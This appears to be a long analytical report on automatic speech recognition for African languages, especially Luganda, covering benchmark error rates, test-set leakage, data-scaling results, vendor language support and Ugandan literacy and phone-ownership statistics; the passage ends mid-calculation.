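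Sahara's word error rate was 16% on general speech, 20% on sentences containing a number and 23% on sentences containing a name. The largest Omnilingual model did no worse on sentences with numbers than on general speech. Word error rate counts every word in a sentence, so these results don't show how often the numbers or names themselves were wrong. For example, a transcript that changes a loan of 50,000 shillings to 15,000 might have only one error in twelve words.

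Sahara's error rate for Luganda is between 16% and 23% in each of the ten subject areas, but its overall rate for conversational Luganda is 39%. An overall rate can't plausibly be that far above the rate in every subject area, so the two results must come from largely different recordings.

The error rates by subject probably come mainly from read sentences, since in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili they are close to the score for read speech. Luganda's average across the ten subjects is 18.7%, against 19.4% for reading. In Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Sahara did better on conversation than on read speech, with error rates of about 7%, but its error rates for every subject were higher, from 8% to 18%. The paper doesn't explain why the subject and conversation figures differ. If the subject figures do come mainly from read sentences, they give little idea of how well Sahara would follow a farmer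 or a patient speaking freely in Luganda.

### When the test looks like the training

A model that has already trained on some of the test clips will do better on them than on new speech. Suppose a fifth of the clips in a test were in the training data, and the model gets 5% of the words wrong on those and 40% on the rest. Its reported WER is then

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%

A user who speaks to it will get the 40%.

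A model's score can be inflated even if it never trained on the exact test clips, because it may have learned the same speakers' voices, the same kind of microphone and similar sentences from other clips in the same corpus. Common Voice and FLEURS supply 46% of the clips in PazaBench, and developers commonly train on both. Meta tuned one of the two MMS models in the test on the training part of FLEURS. Muchai's team warns that developers don't always disclose what they trained on, and recommends using the scores to compare models rather than to predict accuracy on new speech. Even that comparison is fair only if the models have had similar exposure to the test corpora.

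AfriVox-v2 has the same problem. Awobade's team suspects that some systems did better on conversational Kinyarwanda and Swahili because they had trained on the same or similar recordings. Only the 10 hours from podcasts and other public recordings, less than 6% of the conversational audio, were new as a test set.

Familiar material might also explain why larger Omnilingual models improved more on read Luganda than on conversation. From the smallest model to the largest, the error rate fell from 51% to 24% on read speech, but only from 48% to 42% on conversation. Larger models can memorise more of their training data, which would help most with sentences from a well-known corpus. The same pattern could also appear because read speech is cleaner and leaves fewer errors that a larger model can't fix. Recordings of people reading new Luganda sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

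### Supported and usable

Companies decide for themselves what counts as supporting a language. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide, *Speech to text*, listed as supported only languages with a WER below 50%. Afrikaans, Arabic and Swahili were the only African languages on the list. According to the guide, the model would also return text for other languages, but of low quality. The list omitted Amharic, Hausa, Lingala, Malagasy, Shona, Somali and Yoruba, although all seven are in Whisper's training data.

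By late November, OpenAI had removed the threshold from *Speech to text*. The new version gives Whisper's total as 98 languages and says that accuracy varies. It recommends a newer model, gpt-transcribe, and announces that the hosted version of Whisper will shut down in February 2027. It describes the language codes that developers can enter for gpt-transcribe but gives no error rates for individual languages.

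Even a 50% limit is generous. The leading systems get 2% to 3% of words wrong on AA-WER, a benchmark of English speech, according to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*. If each word had an independent 3% chance of error, a ten-word sentence would come out perfect 74% of the time. At 32%, the lowest WER in PazaBench, the chance is about 2%. Errors cluster in practice, so more sentences come out perfect than this suggests, but most will still contain a mistake.

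No single error rate separates usable systems from unusable ones, because how much errors matter depends on the use. Someone who wants the gist of a voice message can tolerate many small spelling errors, but in a payment service, even one wrong digit is unacceptable.

When a recogniser doesn't support a language, it usually produces a transcript anyway instead of an error message. Diack and colleagues measured a WER of 112% on Acholi, a language of northern Uganda that Whisper doesn't list. A user who can't read, or who never sees the transcript, has no easy way to tell that it is wrong.

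Tests in one language at a time also leave out code-switching, which PazaBench doesn't measure. *Intron brings natural African language mixing to voice AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Intron added recognition of mixed speech in 12 African languages, including Luganda, when it released Sahara v2.5 in August 2026. According to the article, the makers of a South African health chatbot found that switching into Zulu was the leading cause of transcription errors in English speech. Intron says that several teams at a competition it organised found Sahara much more accurate than Gemini and Whisper, though slower. The article gives no error rates for mixed Luganda and English.

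### What phones and assistants accept

Google publishes the most detailed lists of supported languages, and they differ between services. *Live API की सुविधाओं के बारे में गाइड*, the Hindi edition of a Google developer guide, covers Gemini 3.8 Live, which holds spoken conversations. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* covers spoken translation, and Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* covers live captions and dictation.

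| Service | African languages listed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live, conversation | Afrikaans, Akan, Amharic, Arabic, Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Oromo, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Tswana, Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Afrikaans, Akan, Amharic, Arabic, Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Zulu |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | Afrikaans, Amharic, Egyptian Arabic, Hausa, Cape Verdean Creole, Lingala, Swahili |

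Only Afrikaans, Amharic, Arabic, Hausa and Swahili are on all three lists. A Yoruba speaker can hold a conversation with Gemini but can't get live captions from the transcription model, while a Lingala speaker can get live captions but can't hold a conversation with Gemini. Igbo, which has tens of millions of speakers, is on none of the lists.

Newer models are already replacing some of these. Li and Crew (2026) announced Google's latest voice models on 2 December in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. According to *Google launches Gemini 4 Live, Live Translate* (Times of Oman, 2026), the conversational model is available in the Gemini app, and the translation model, which supports more than 70 languages, is arriving in Google Translate and Google Meet. The lists in the table may therefore be out of date for people who use these apps.

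The microphone button in the Gemini app, a separate feature, has accepted more than 70 languages since June 2026, and users can mix them in one request without changing any settings (Gangwar, 2026, *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users*). Google's undated help page, *Change Gemini's language*, still says that the language setting affects which languages the microphone recognises.

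Google's older voice tools accept more African languages than any of the three Gemini models. In October 2024 Google extended Voice Search and voice typing on its phone keyboard to 12 more African languages, for a total of 25, and voice input in Google Translate to 22. The additions included Igbo, Shona, Nigerian Pidgin and Kikuyu. Adding Chichewa brought voice input to about 65% of Malawi's population, according to Lifestyle and Tech's *Google announces 15 more African languages across Voice Search and more* (2024). Imam and colleagues stated in 2025 that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant recognised no African languages. That may be true of the assistants themselves, but by then many Africans could already dictate a message or a search in their own language.

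Some services recognise more languages than they can produce speech in. GPT-Realtime-Translate, which OpenAI released to developers in May 2026, takes speech in more than 70 languages but translates it into only 13, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Two people can each hear the other in their own language only if both languages are among the 13.

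Luganda isn't on any of the three Gemini lists or among the languages Google added in 2024. Yet Gemini 3 Flash made fewer errors on conversational Luganda than any other system in Intron's test, including Sahara, which does list the language.

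## How much does more data improve recognition?

A few dozen hours of transcribed speech are often enough to turn a recogniser that gets nearly every word wrong into one that gets most right. After that, each extra hour helps less. The number of hours is also a poor predictor of accuracy. In one comparison of 19 languages, Luganda had the lowest error rate with fewer than 40 hours of training speech, while five Ethiopian languages with 180 to 200 hours each had error rates roughly two to three times as high.

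### One language, from 1 hour to 1,400

Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, fine-tuned Whisper-large-v3 on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda and tested every version on the same 1,000 clips. These are most of their results:

| Hours of training speech | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 25.4% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 17.0% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
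| 100 | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| 200 | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 1,400 | 7.1% | 1.9% |

From 50 hours upwards, a simple formula matches the WERs to within 0.3 points, where *h* is the number of hours:

WER(*h*) ≈ 12.5% × (*h*/50)<sup>−0.17</sup>

Each doubling of the data removes about 11% of the remaining errors, so halving the error rate takes nearly six doublings, or about 60 times as much speech. If this trend continued, a team with 50 hours of speech and a 12.5% error rate would need about 3,000 hours to reach 6%.

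The recordings are clean, and Akera's team warns that the test lacks the noise and variety of voices that a real service would encounter. The same number of hours can give a much worse result with other recordings. Nahabwe and colleagues also fine-tuned a Whisper model on 200 hours of Kinyarwanda, and its WER was 32.4%, compared with 9.8% for Akera's model. They used speech from Common Voice and a smaller model, Whisper-small, which is about a sixth the size of Akera's.

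Akera and colleagues advise collecting 50 to 200 hours of speech and then improving the quality of the data instead of adding more. Their evidence for the second step comes from a Kikuyu model trained on 270 hours, which had an average WER of 30.3%. They attributed the errors in 38.6% of the clips with a WER of 40% or more to unclear human transcripts. That share may be too high, because they sorted the clips by simple rules, one of which counted any very short transcript with a high WER as unclear, and some of those could be ordinary recognition errors.

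### Four models in 13 languages

Nahabwe and colleagues compared Whisper-small, XLS-R, MMS and W2v-BERT, a Meta model pretrained on 4.5 million hours of untranscribed audio. They fine-tuned the models on 1 to 100 hours in most languages, 200 in Luganda and Kinyarwanda, and 400 in Swahili. The curves have very different shapes, as these WERs show:

| Hours | Luganda, Whisper | Luganda, MMS | Swahili, XLS-R | Swahili, MMS |
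|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 48.2% | 51.2% | 31.2% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 30.1% | 48.5% | 26.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 24.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 20.5% | 42.7% | 16.1% | 21.0% |
| 400 | – | – | 11.4% | 20.9% |

MMS performs well with little training data, but adding more barely improves it. In Swahili, 400 times as much speech lowered its word error rate by only four percentage points. XLS-R improved much more, going from over twice the error rate of MMS with the least data to about half with the most.

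*How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar plateau. In six languages, going from 150 to 450 hours lowered the CER of MMS by only 0.7 points. Microsoft's Phi-4 improved in five of the languages up to 300 hours but got five points worse in Swahili. Adding data to a model that has stopped improving therefore brings little benefit, and changing the model may help more.

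The next table shows the number of languages in which each model had the lowest WER in Nahabwe's tests, before the team added any language model. It omits Kinyarwanda, which the team tested with a different set of models.

| Hours | Languages tested | W2v-BERT | MMS | XLS-R | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
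| 50 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With very little speech data, W2v-BERT and MMS are the safest choices. The two tied in Zulu at 5 hours. From 20 hours on, the best model depends on the language. In their discussion, Nahabwe and colleagues credit Whisper with strong results at 1 to 10 hours, but Whisper came first in only one of the 36 comparisons at those sizes.

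The kind of speech also matters. In Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, the best models had WERs of 2% to 8% after training on 50 hours of read speech from NCHLT. In Bemba, the best model still had a WER of 36% after 100 hours of recorded conversations. In Akan, W2v-BERT stopped improving at about 30% after only 20 hours. WER sometimes rose with more data, as it did for Whisper in Shona, from 26.8% at 50 hours to 30.9% at 100. Each setting has only one reported result, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

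### Text, untranscribed audio and synthetic speech

In Luganda, adding a language model built from written text reduced errors slightly more than adding 199 hours of transcribed speech. W2v-BERT had a WER of 39.8% after fine-tuning on 200 hours of transcribed speech without a language model. With one hour of speech and a language model built from 9.2 million words of Luganda text, its WER was 38.2%. With both the 200 hours and the language model, it reached 16.3%, the lowest WER for Luganda in the study.

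Overlap between the language model's training text and the test sentences may explain part of that gain. A public collection of Luganda text could easily include some of the sentences that Common Voice volunteers read aloud, and a language model trained on the exact test sentences will favour the right answers. Nahabwe and colleagues don't mention removing the test sentences from the training text.

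Untranscribed audio can also make up for missing transcripts. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) reports a WER of 3.2% on Swahili Common Voice, compared with 8.3% for the best earlier academic result it cites. The developers first trained an existing model further on untranscribed Swahili, treating the model's own transcripts as correct, then fine-tuned it on only about 11 hours of transcribed speech.

Another option is to generate the speech. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) had a large language model write sentences and a synthetic voice read them. They then fine-tuned a recogniser on a mixture of real and synthetic recordings. In Hausa, a recogniser trained on 250 hours of each performed as well as one trained on 500 hours of real speech. They estimated that synthetic speech cost less than 1% as much as real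 recordings, excluding set-up costs for both.

The gains were less certain in languages with less data. In Chichewa, adding two hours of synthetic speech for every hour of real speech cut WER by about 6.5% in relative terms, which would lower a WER of 40% to 37.4%. In Dholuo, a Kenyan language, the result depended on the test. The method also needs recordings for building a voice and a language model that writes well in the language, and the languages with the least data often have neither.

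Better models have also lowered error rates. The word error rate on a fixed test in Fongbe, a language of Benin, fell from 44% in 2016 to 9.5% with a fine-tuned MMS model, according to *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026).

### Fine-tuning on WAXAL

WAXAL, the corpus of recordings of people describing pictures, allows the same comparison of models before and after fine-tuning in 19 languages. Diack and colleagues, who built it, tested Whisper, MMS and Gemma 3n, a small Google model that accepts text and sound. They trained at least three versions of each model for every language, 192 in all.

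| Model | Average WER before | Average WER after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 122.5% | 51.2% | 58% |
| Gemma 3n | 98.1% | 43.4% | 56% |
| MMS-1B | 51.2% | 42.3% | 17% |

MMS improved least because it started far ahead, and it still finished with the lowest average. The 17% figure also understates its improvement, because the "before" average covers the 17 languages that MMS already supported, while the "after" average adds Dagbani and Ikposo, which are both harder than average. Across the original 17 languages, the average fell to 40.1%, a reduction of 22%.

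Whisper's average word error rate (WER) is high partly because it failed in two languages. After fine-tuning, its WER was still 93% in Amharic and 106% in Malagasy, where it repeated itself in about 87% of clips. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller Whisper-small on the same corpus and got 30% in Amharic and 19% in Malagasy, so the training method is a more likely cause of the failures than a lack of data.

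Diack's team also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how much of the meaning survived in Gemma's transcripts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.74. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic rated 99 of the transcripts, and their scores correlated fairly well with Gemini's (0.71). Nobody checked the ratings in the other 17 languages, and some look odd. Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, scored higher than Luganda (0.84 versus 0.80), although Gemma got 43% of the words wrong in Wolaytta and 27% in Luganda.

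Olufemi and colleagues tested a wider range of models. Before fine-tuning, the best model that covered all 19 languages was the largest Omnilingual model, with an average WER of 52.3%. These are the averages after fine-tuning in each language:

| Fine-tuned model | Parameters | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny | 38 million | 44.8% |
| Whisper-Small | 242 million | 38.3% |
| MMS-300M | 315 million | 36.2% |
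| Omnilingual, CTC form | 325 million | 35.0% |
| Omnilingual, LLM form | 1.6 billion | 31.5% |

Even Whisper-Tiny, with less than a hundredth of the parameters, beat the largest Omnilingual model as released. The gains from fine-tuning varied widely by language. In Wolaytta, the lowest word error rate (WER) fell from 85% to 37%. In Lingala there was no gain, as MMS-1B had a WER of 29.5% as released, slightly better than the best fine-tuned model's 30.1%.

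### Five Ugandan languages

Five Ugandan languages in WAXAL make a good comparison because Makerere University collected the speech for all of them in the same way. Four are Bantu, and the fifth, Acholi, is Nilotic. The figures come from Olufemi's tests.

| Language | Training hours | Largest Omnilingual, as released: WER | Omnilingual LLM, fine-tuned: WER | Omnilingual LLM, fine-tuned: CER | Whisper-Small, fine-tuned: WER |
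|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 37 | 31.9% | 11.2% | 2.8% | 24.9% |
| Nyankole | 41 | 42.9% | 31.2% | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| Acholi | 26 | 60.7% | 33.1% | 13.7% | 43.9% |
| Soga | 40 | 64.1% | 42.8% | 8.4% | 54.3% |
| Masaaba | 39 | 66.3% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 58.2% |

Luganda has slightly less training speech than Nyankole, Soga and Masaaba, but its error rate is about a third or a quarter of theirs. Pretraining is an obvious explanation, because Luganda had a large collection on Common Voice years before WAXAL, and the five languages' error rates were already in the same order before fine-tuning.

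Pretraining probably isn't the whole reason, though. None of the five languages is on Whisper's language list, yet after fine-tuning it also did far better in Luganda than in the others. The Luganda recordings may be easier to recognise, or the language's standard spelling may make the transcripts more consistent. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

Across all 19 languages, the number of training hours is only weakly related to the final WER. Their rank correlation is about −0.19, where −1 would mean that more hours always went with a lower WER.

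Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, is the extreme case. It had 82 hours of training speech, more than twice as much as Luganda, but no fine-tuned model got its word error rate (WER) below 69%. Its transcripts use two nearly identical letters for one vowel. Treating these as the same letter lowered WER by less than a percentage point. Ignoring the difference between these letters and ordinary *u* and *v* lowered it by 10 to 13 points, but it was still near 60%.

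Disagreement between human transcribers also limits how low a measured error rate can go. WAXAL's double transcriptions differed in 4.8% of characters. If these differences fell at random, they would affect 22% of five-letter words. In practice they cluster, so the share is smaller, but a perfect recogniser would still appear to make mistakes.

### Speech from other languages

Training one model on several languages saves effort and loses little accuracy, as long as each language has its own data. Olufemi and colleagues trained a single Omnilingual model on all 19 languages, and its average WER was 32.5%, one point higher than the average for models trained separately on each language. Training the shared model for four times as long reduced the gap to 0.7 points. In Luganda, this longer-trained model had a WER of 11.5%, compared with 11.2% for the Luganda-only model. The team trained each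 model only once, so it cautions that differences of about a point could change if the training were repeated.

Leaving a language out of training has a much larger effect. For each of seven languages, the team fine-tuned Omnilingual on the other 18 and then tested it on the one left out.

| Language | As released | Trained on the other 18 | Larger model with ten examples | Trained on the language itself |
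|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 43.7% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 29.7% |
| Ewe | 57.2% | 96.7% | 53.7% | 28.7% |
| Acholi | 64.8% | 90.8% | 46.4% | 33.0% |
| Malagasy | 28.5% | 75.5% | 26.9% | 11.7% |

The other three languages followed the same pattern. Training only on other languages made the model 6 to 47 points worse on the missing language than it was as released, probably because the training overwrote what the model had learned in pretraining. Giving a larger version of the model ten transcribed clips of the missing language helped, but its WER was still 19 points higher on average than that of a model trained on the language.

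Olufemi's team didn't test whether it helps to train a model on a related language first and then on a small amount of the target language. Mukiibi and colleagues trained theirs on Kinyarwanda before Luganda, and it had a WER of 33% on Luganda Common Voice. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues later used the same software to train an English model directly on Luganda and reached 23% on a Common Voice test of the same length. The better score didn't require the Kinyarwanda step, but that step may still have helped, because the two projects also used different training speech and language models.

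*NUFO* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) presents Nufo, a benchmark of about 175 hours for Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. It combines three sources, added in this order: the Ewe part of WAXAL, recordings of the Bible, and Common Voice clips in Mina, a close relative of Ewe. The two additions more than tripled the number of training clips, from 16,078 to 52,417, but Whisper-medium's word error rate fell only from 39.7% to 38.7% with the Bible recordings, and to 38.0% once Mina was added.

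A mismatch between the added speech and the test could explain why the gain was so small, but it can't fully explain the result for the Bible recordings, because the test errors the team quotes include biblical sentences. The scores also count punctuation, and without it the best WER is 33.9%.

### A different kind of speech

The fine-tuned Omnilingual model had a WER of 51.3% on read Luganda, against 11.2% on picture descriptions. More broadly, fine-tuning on WAXAL raised the model's average WER on FLEURS from 36.7% to 42.0% across the six languages in both datasets, with only Amharic improving.

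Models that initially recognized the languages poorly improved on both kinds of speech. In tests by Diack and colleagues, fine-tuning on WAXAL lowered Whisper's average error rate on FLEURS from 105% to 59%, and Gemma's from 84% to 62%. The error rate of MMS, which Meta had already trained on FLEURS, rose from 36% to 42%.

Diack's team also trained MMS separately on each corpus. On the Luganda sentences in FLEURS, WER was 46% after training on WAXAL and 39% after training on FLEURS. The mismatch between training and test data therefore accounts for only seven points of the error, and the FLEURS sentences are hard for MMS even after training on the same kind of material.

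Results on Sunbird AI's SALT recordings were more encouraging. There, fine-tuning on WAXAL took Gemma's WER in Luganda from 93% to 30%.

### Luganda from 65% to 11%

Put in order of publication, the results for Luganda look like rapid progress:

| Year | Model | Luganda training speech | Test | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Coqui | 83 hours of radio | Radio | 65.1% |
| 2022 | Coqui | 107 hours of radio, 162 of read speech | Radio | 47% |
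| 2022 | Coqui | The same | Common Voice | 33% |
| 2024 | Coqui | Common Voice | Common Voice | 23% |
| 2024 | XLS-R | 113 hours of read speech | Common Voice | 12% |
| 2025 | W2v-BERT | 200 hours of read speech | Read speech | 16.3% |
| 2026 | Omnilingual | 37 hours of picture descriptions | Picture descriptions | 11.2% |
| 2026 | Omnilingual | The same | FLEURS | 51.3% |

These figures don't form a single trend, because the test changes along with the model and the data. The 65% figure comes from radio recordings and the 12% figure from volunteers reading short sentences. None of the later teams in the table tested on the radio recordings, so these results don't show how well a current model would do on them.

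The two radio results come from the same test set, 1.8 hours of audio from one station. Between the first result and the second, Mukiibi and colleagues more than tripled the training speech, counting the read sentences, and increased the language model's text from 80,000 to 500,000 sentences. They made both changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the 18-point improvement.

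On Common Voice, the fall from 33% to 12% came mostly from changes other than more transcribed speech. The XLS-R model was trained on only 113 hours of transcribed speech, less than half of what the 33% model used. But it was also pretrained on a vast amount of audio and used a language model built from Luganda text that Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues had collected. They had collected the text partly to supply sentences for Common Voice, so it may have included some test sentences, and they don't mention removing them in their description of the experiment.

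Training and test sets can share recordings as well as text. Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, ran a Luganda speech recognition contest from October 2021 to January 2022. In a 2021 post on the contest's forum, *Data leakage is still a problem*, a participant reported that half of the 7,067 test clips were already in Common Voice, with 2,330 in its public training set and 1,218 in its development set, which developers use to check a model during training. Zindi replied that it had dealt with the leak in another post, which confirms the problem but not the participant's count.

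Teams can create the same problem by accident when they combine corpora. While building Nufo, Keli and colleagues compared the audio files and removed 699 recordings that were in both the training and test sets. Some speakers may still be in both. Diack and colleagues found that average WER across 13 WAXAL languages rose by two to three points when no test speaker was also in the training data.

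## What do people lose when voice services do not understand their language?

A phone service that understood only English would probably miss between two-fifths and two-thirds of Uganda's phone owners. It is much harder to establish what those people lose, because surveys show large gaps in information, schooling and redress but rarely separate the effects of language from those of poverty, distance or a bad network.

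### Who depends on speech

People who can't read are the most obvious group affected. The Uganda Bureau of Statistics' *National Population and Housing Census 2024* (2024) found that 74% of people aged 10 and over could read and write in at least one language, which leaves about eight million who could not.

Being able to read isn't enough if the text is in another language. The census counts someone who reads only Luganda as literate, but she can't read an English menu. In the Ugandan reading programme described in USAID's *Early Grade Reading Assessment EGRA Brief 004*, children first learn to read in their local language and gradually add English until lessons switch to English in Primary 4. A child who leaves school around then may never read English comfortably.

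Literacy figures don't identify people who can read but need speech technology because of a disability. A blind person may read Braille fluently and still need a synthetic voice to use a phone. Without a Luganda voice, the phone may read Luganda text aloud with English pronunciation. People who can't type because of a hand injury need speech recognition, as do deaf people who rely on automatic captions.

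The regions where fewest people can read are also the ones where fewest have a phone:

| Area | Can read and write | Own a mobile phone | Have used the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | 93.9% | 73.4% | 40.3% |
| Buganda, outside Kampala | 84.0% | 55.5% | 15.2% |
| Acholi | 70.8% | 34.4% | 6.5% |
| West Nile | 59.1% | 29.5% | 3.9% |
| Karamoja | 25.4% | 20.1% | 3.2% |
| Uganda | 74.0% | 43.3% | 8.9% |

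Luganda has the best speech recognisers of any Ugandan language, but most people in the region where it is spoken can already read. A voice service would in principle help far more people in Karamoja, in the north-east, but only one in five people there, and 15% of women, have their own phone. All these figures are for people aged 10 and over.

Other surveys have found higher phone ownership than the census. FinScope Uganda (2024), a survey of how 3,176 people aged 16 and over manage their money, found that 72% owned a mobile phone and 26% had internet access. Part of the difference is that the census figure includes 10- to 17-year-olds. Without them, phone ownership in the census rises from 43% to 59%, still 13 points below FinScope's figure. Phone sharing also matters, since 76% of households in the census had at least one member with a phone.

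Most of these phones are not smartphones. According to Kampala Post's *TikTok Surges Ahead as Uganda’s Digital Habits Shift*, Uganda had 20.3 million smartphones, 24.7 million feature phones and 13.3 million basic phones in March 2026. Smartphones were 35% of the total, but this doesn't mean that 35% of Ugandans had one, since there were 58.3 million devices for about 46 million people. A voice service can work on any of these phones because the caller only has to dial a number and the speech recogniser runs on a computer elsewhere.

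### How many people an English-only service would miss

Schooling is a rough substitute for knowledge of English. The census breaks down both the population and phone ownership by schooling, which makes an estimate possible:

| Highest schooling | People aged 10+ (millions) | Phone owners (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.85 | 1.85 |
| Some primary | 12.28 | 3.43 |
| Completed primary | 3.52 | 2.03 |
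| Some secondary | 3.53 | 1.88 |
| Completed secondary | 3.35 | 2.72 |
| Beyond secondary | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| All, including not stated | 31.39 | 13.59 |

If anyone who finished primary school can hold a simple conversation in English, the service misses the phone owners in the first two rows, or 5.3 million people (39%). If discussing a loan or an illness in English takes a completed secondary education, the service misses the first four rows, or 9.2 million owners (68%).

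The same two assumptions applied to everyone aged 10 and over give 19.1 million people (61%) and 26.2 million (83%). Those shares are too high for adults, because many of the children are still at school. But even if all 9.15 million 10- to 17-year-olds were in the first two rows, those rows would also include about 10 million adults, or 45% of all adults. This barely affects the estimate for phone owners, because only 3% of them are under 18.

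Schooling could understate or overstate how much English people know. Some people learn English at work or in town without finishing school, while others finish primary school with very little of it. allAfrica's *Ugandan Pupils Struggle With Reading and Comprehension, Uwezo Report Shows* reports that literacy among pupils ranges from 29% in the north to 61% in the centre. The head of Uwezo, which tests children's learning, says in the article that the problem extends to upper primary. The upper estimate may therefore be closer to the truth for any service that has to discuss something complicated.

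Adding Luganda would help only some of the people left out. About 11 million people speak it, roughly a quarter of Uganda's population, and many of them also know English.

Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), a guest article on ICTworks by the language nonprofit CLEAR Global, cites government figures for parts of the country where 81% of women can't read and only 20% understand Portuguese. If the second figure also refers to women, a Portuguese text service would reach at most 19% of them and a Portuguese voice service at most 20%. Speech would make almost no difference there unless it was in a local language. The article doesn't name the districts, so the figures can't be applied to Mozambique as a whole.

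### No service at all

Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), in *African languages for AI*, argue that the shortage of language data denies many Africans health information, educational materials and the productivity gains of AI in their own languages. All three lead parts of the African Next Voices recording project and know the field well, but they don't quantify the loss, and the evidence varies a lot between areas of life.

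#### Health

A health line could take a question such as "My child has been vomiting since last night. What should I do?" and answer in the caller's language, or pass the call to a nurse. Without such a line, people ask a health worker, a relative or a neighbour, or wait for something useful on the radio.

Many Ugandans lack basic health information. In the census, only a third of respondents recognised that it might signal an outbreak of disease when three or more people from separate households have vomiting, diarrhoea or stomach pain within 24 hours. Very few people look for health information online. Of 2.8 million internet users, about 17,000 gave it as their purpose, but each person seems to have been counted under only one purpose, so the real number is probably higher.

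These figures show that people lack information, but language is only an inferred cause. A better test would compare people in the same district who speak a language offered by a health line with those who don't.

#### Farming

A farmer could describe spots on a cassava leaf to a voice service that understood their language, and hear the likely disease and what to do about it. Farmers currently get that advice from government or charity field staff, traders, other farmers and the radio. FinScope Uganda found that 22% of adults named crop failure, livestock deaths or drought as the worst financial event of the past year, and that only 32% of farmers took steps to prevent or treat crop and animal diseases.

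Better advice could surely have prevented some of that damage. It is unknown how much a Luganda or Acholi voice service would have prevented, because a farmer who knows the right treatment may still be unable to pay for it.

The survey also found that only a quarter of adults were aware of "climate change adaptation", yet 41% of farmers used improved seeds or livestock, which the survey counts as a form of adaptation. This suggests that some people practise adaptation without knowing the official term. A service built from translated policy documents could therefore fail to answer a farmer's question even if it recognised every word.

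#### Money

A voice service could tell a customer the fee before a transfer, read out a balance or record a complaint. Of the five areas, financial services has the best-documented losses. The *Uganda 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026), by the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, covered users of digital financial services. Of those who had lost money in the past year to fraud, unexpected fees or poor service, only 27% sought redress. Among people who sought redress for lost funds, 20% got some or all of the money back. Of the agents who handle cash for these services, 27% had no visible price list.

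A complaints line in Luganda might raise the first of these numbers, but so few people recover anything that a customer who understands the process perfectly may reasonably decide not to bother. Network trouble, the most common complaint in the survey, affected 74% of users and had nothing to do with language. In FinScope, the main barriers to formal financial services were cost, relevance and awareness. Language could be part of the last two, but the survey doesn't measure it separately.

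#### Education

Software that recognizes children's speech could point out the words a pupil gets wrong when she reads aloud in Luganda, which a teacher with a very large class can't do for everyone. allAfrica visited a school with 1,712 pupils in Tororo District, in eastern Uganda. In its Primary 6 English class, pupils had to build sentences with new English words and then explain them in their own language, and only some managed.

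The reading gap between regions is well documented. Central Uganda does best, which the report attributes to its better-established schools. Speech technology can't explain the lead of Luganda-speaking pupils there, because reading software is hardly a normal part of Ugandan schooling. According to USAID, teaching in the mother tongue in the early years improves reading. This makes tools in local languages a sensible idea, but it doesn't show that they would work.

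#### Justice and public services

Ugandan courts work in English and use interpreters for people who don't speak it. A voice service that understood their languages could explain a summons, help someone file a land complaint or transcribe testimony in the language the witness used. People plausibly lose out without one, but this is almost entirely an inference, because no survey has counted the cases that people dropped or lost for lack of such a service.

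The closest official figures are for online government services. In the census, 13.9% of people with post-secondary education had used one, compared with 1.0% of those with no formal schooling. Much of this gap reflects who gets online at all, rather than trouble with language or literacy when using the services. Only 1.7% of people with no schooling had used the internet, compared with 51.5% of the most educated group. The few people with no schooling who do get online seem at least as likely as other internet users to use government services, perhaps because somebody helps them. A voice service over an ordinary phone call could reach people who are offline, whereas adding Luganda speech to a government website would not.

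### A service that gets it wrong

A voice service that mishears people harms them differently than having no service does. Someone without a health line may ask a nurse, but they may not if a health line has confidently given them the wrong dose.

In Luganda, *amakumi abiri* is 20 and *amakumi asatu* is 30, so one wrong word can raise a payment or a dose by half. A wrong name can send money or a medical record to the wrong person. Tests have shown that speech recognisers make mistakes in sentences with names and numbers, but it is still an inference that these mistakes injure or impoverish people. Marivate and colleagues describe AI in African languages as "sometimes" unsafe because of mistranslation and poor transcription, but they don't give a case of someone being harmed. There may be few documented cases because few such services exist, or because nobody collects them.

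Rare errors would still add up. Uganda's mobile money services, which let people send and store money by phone, handled 2.37 billion transactions in one quarter, according to Kampala Post. Suppose that 1% of these moved to voice, that the software misheard the amount in 1% of those, and that customers caught nine mistakes in ten when the service read the amount back:

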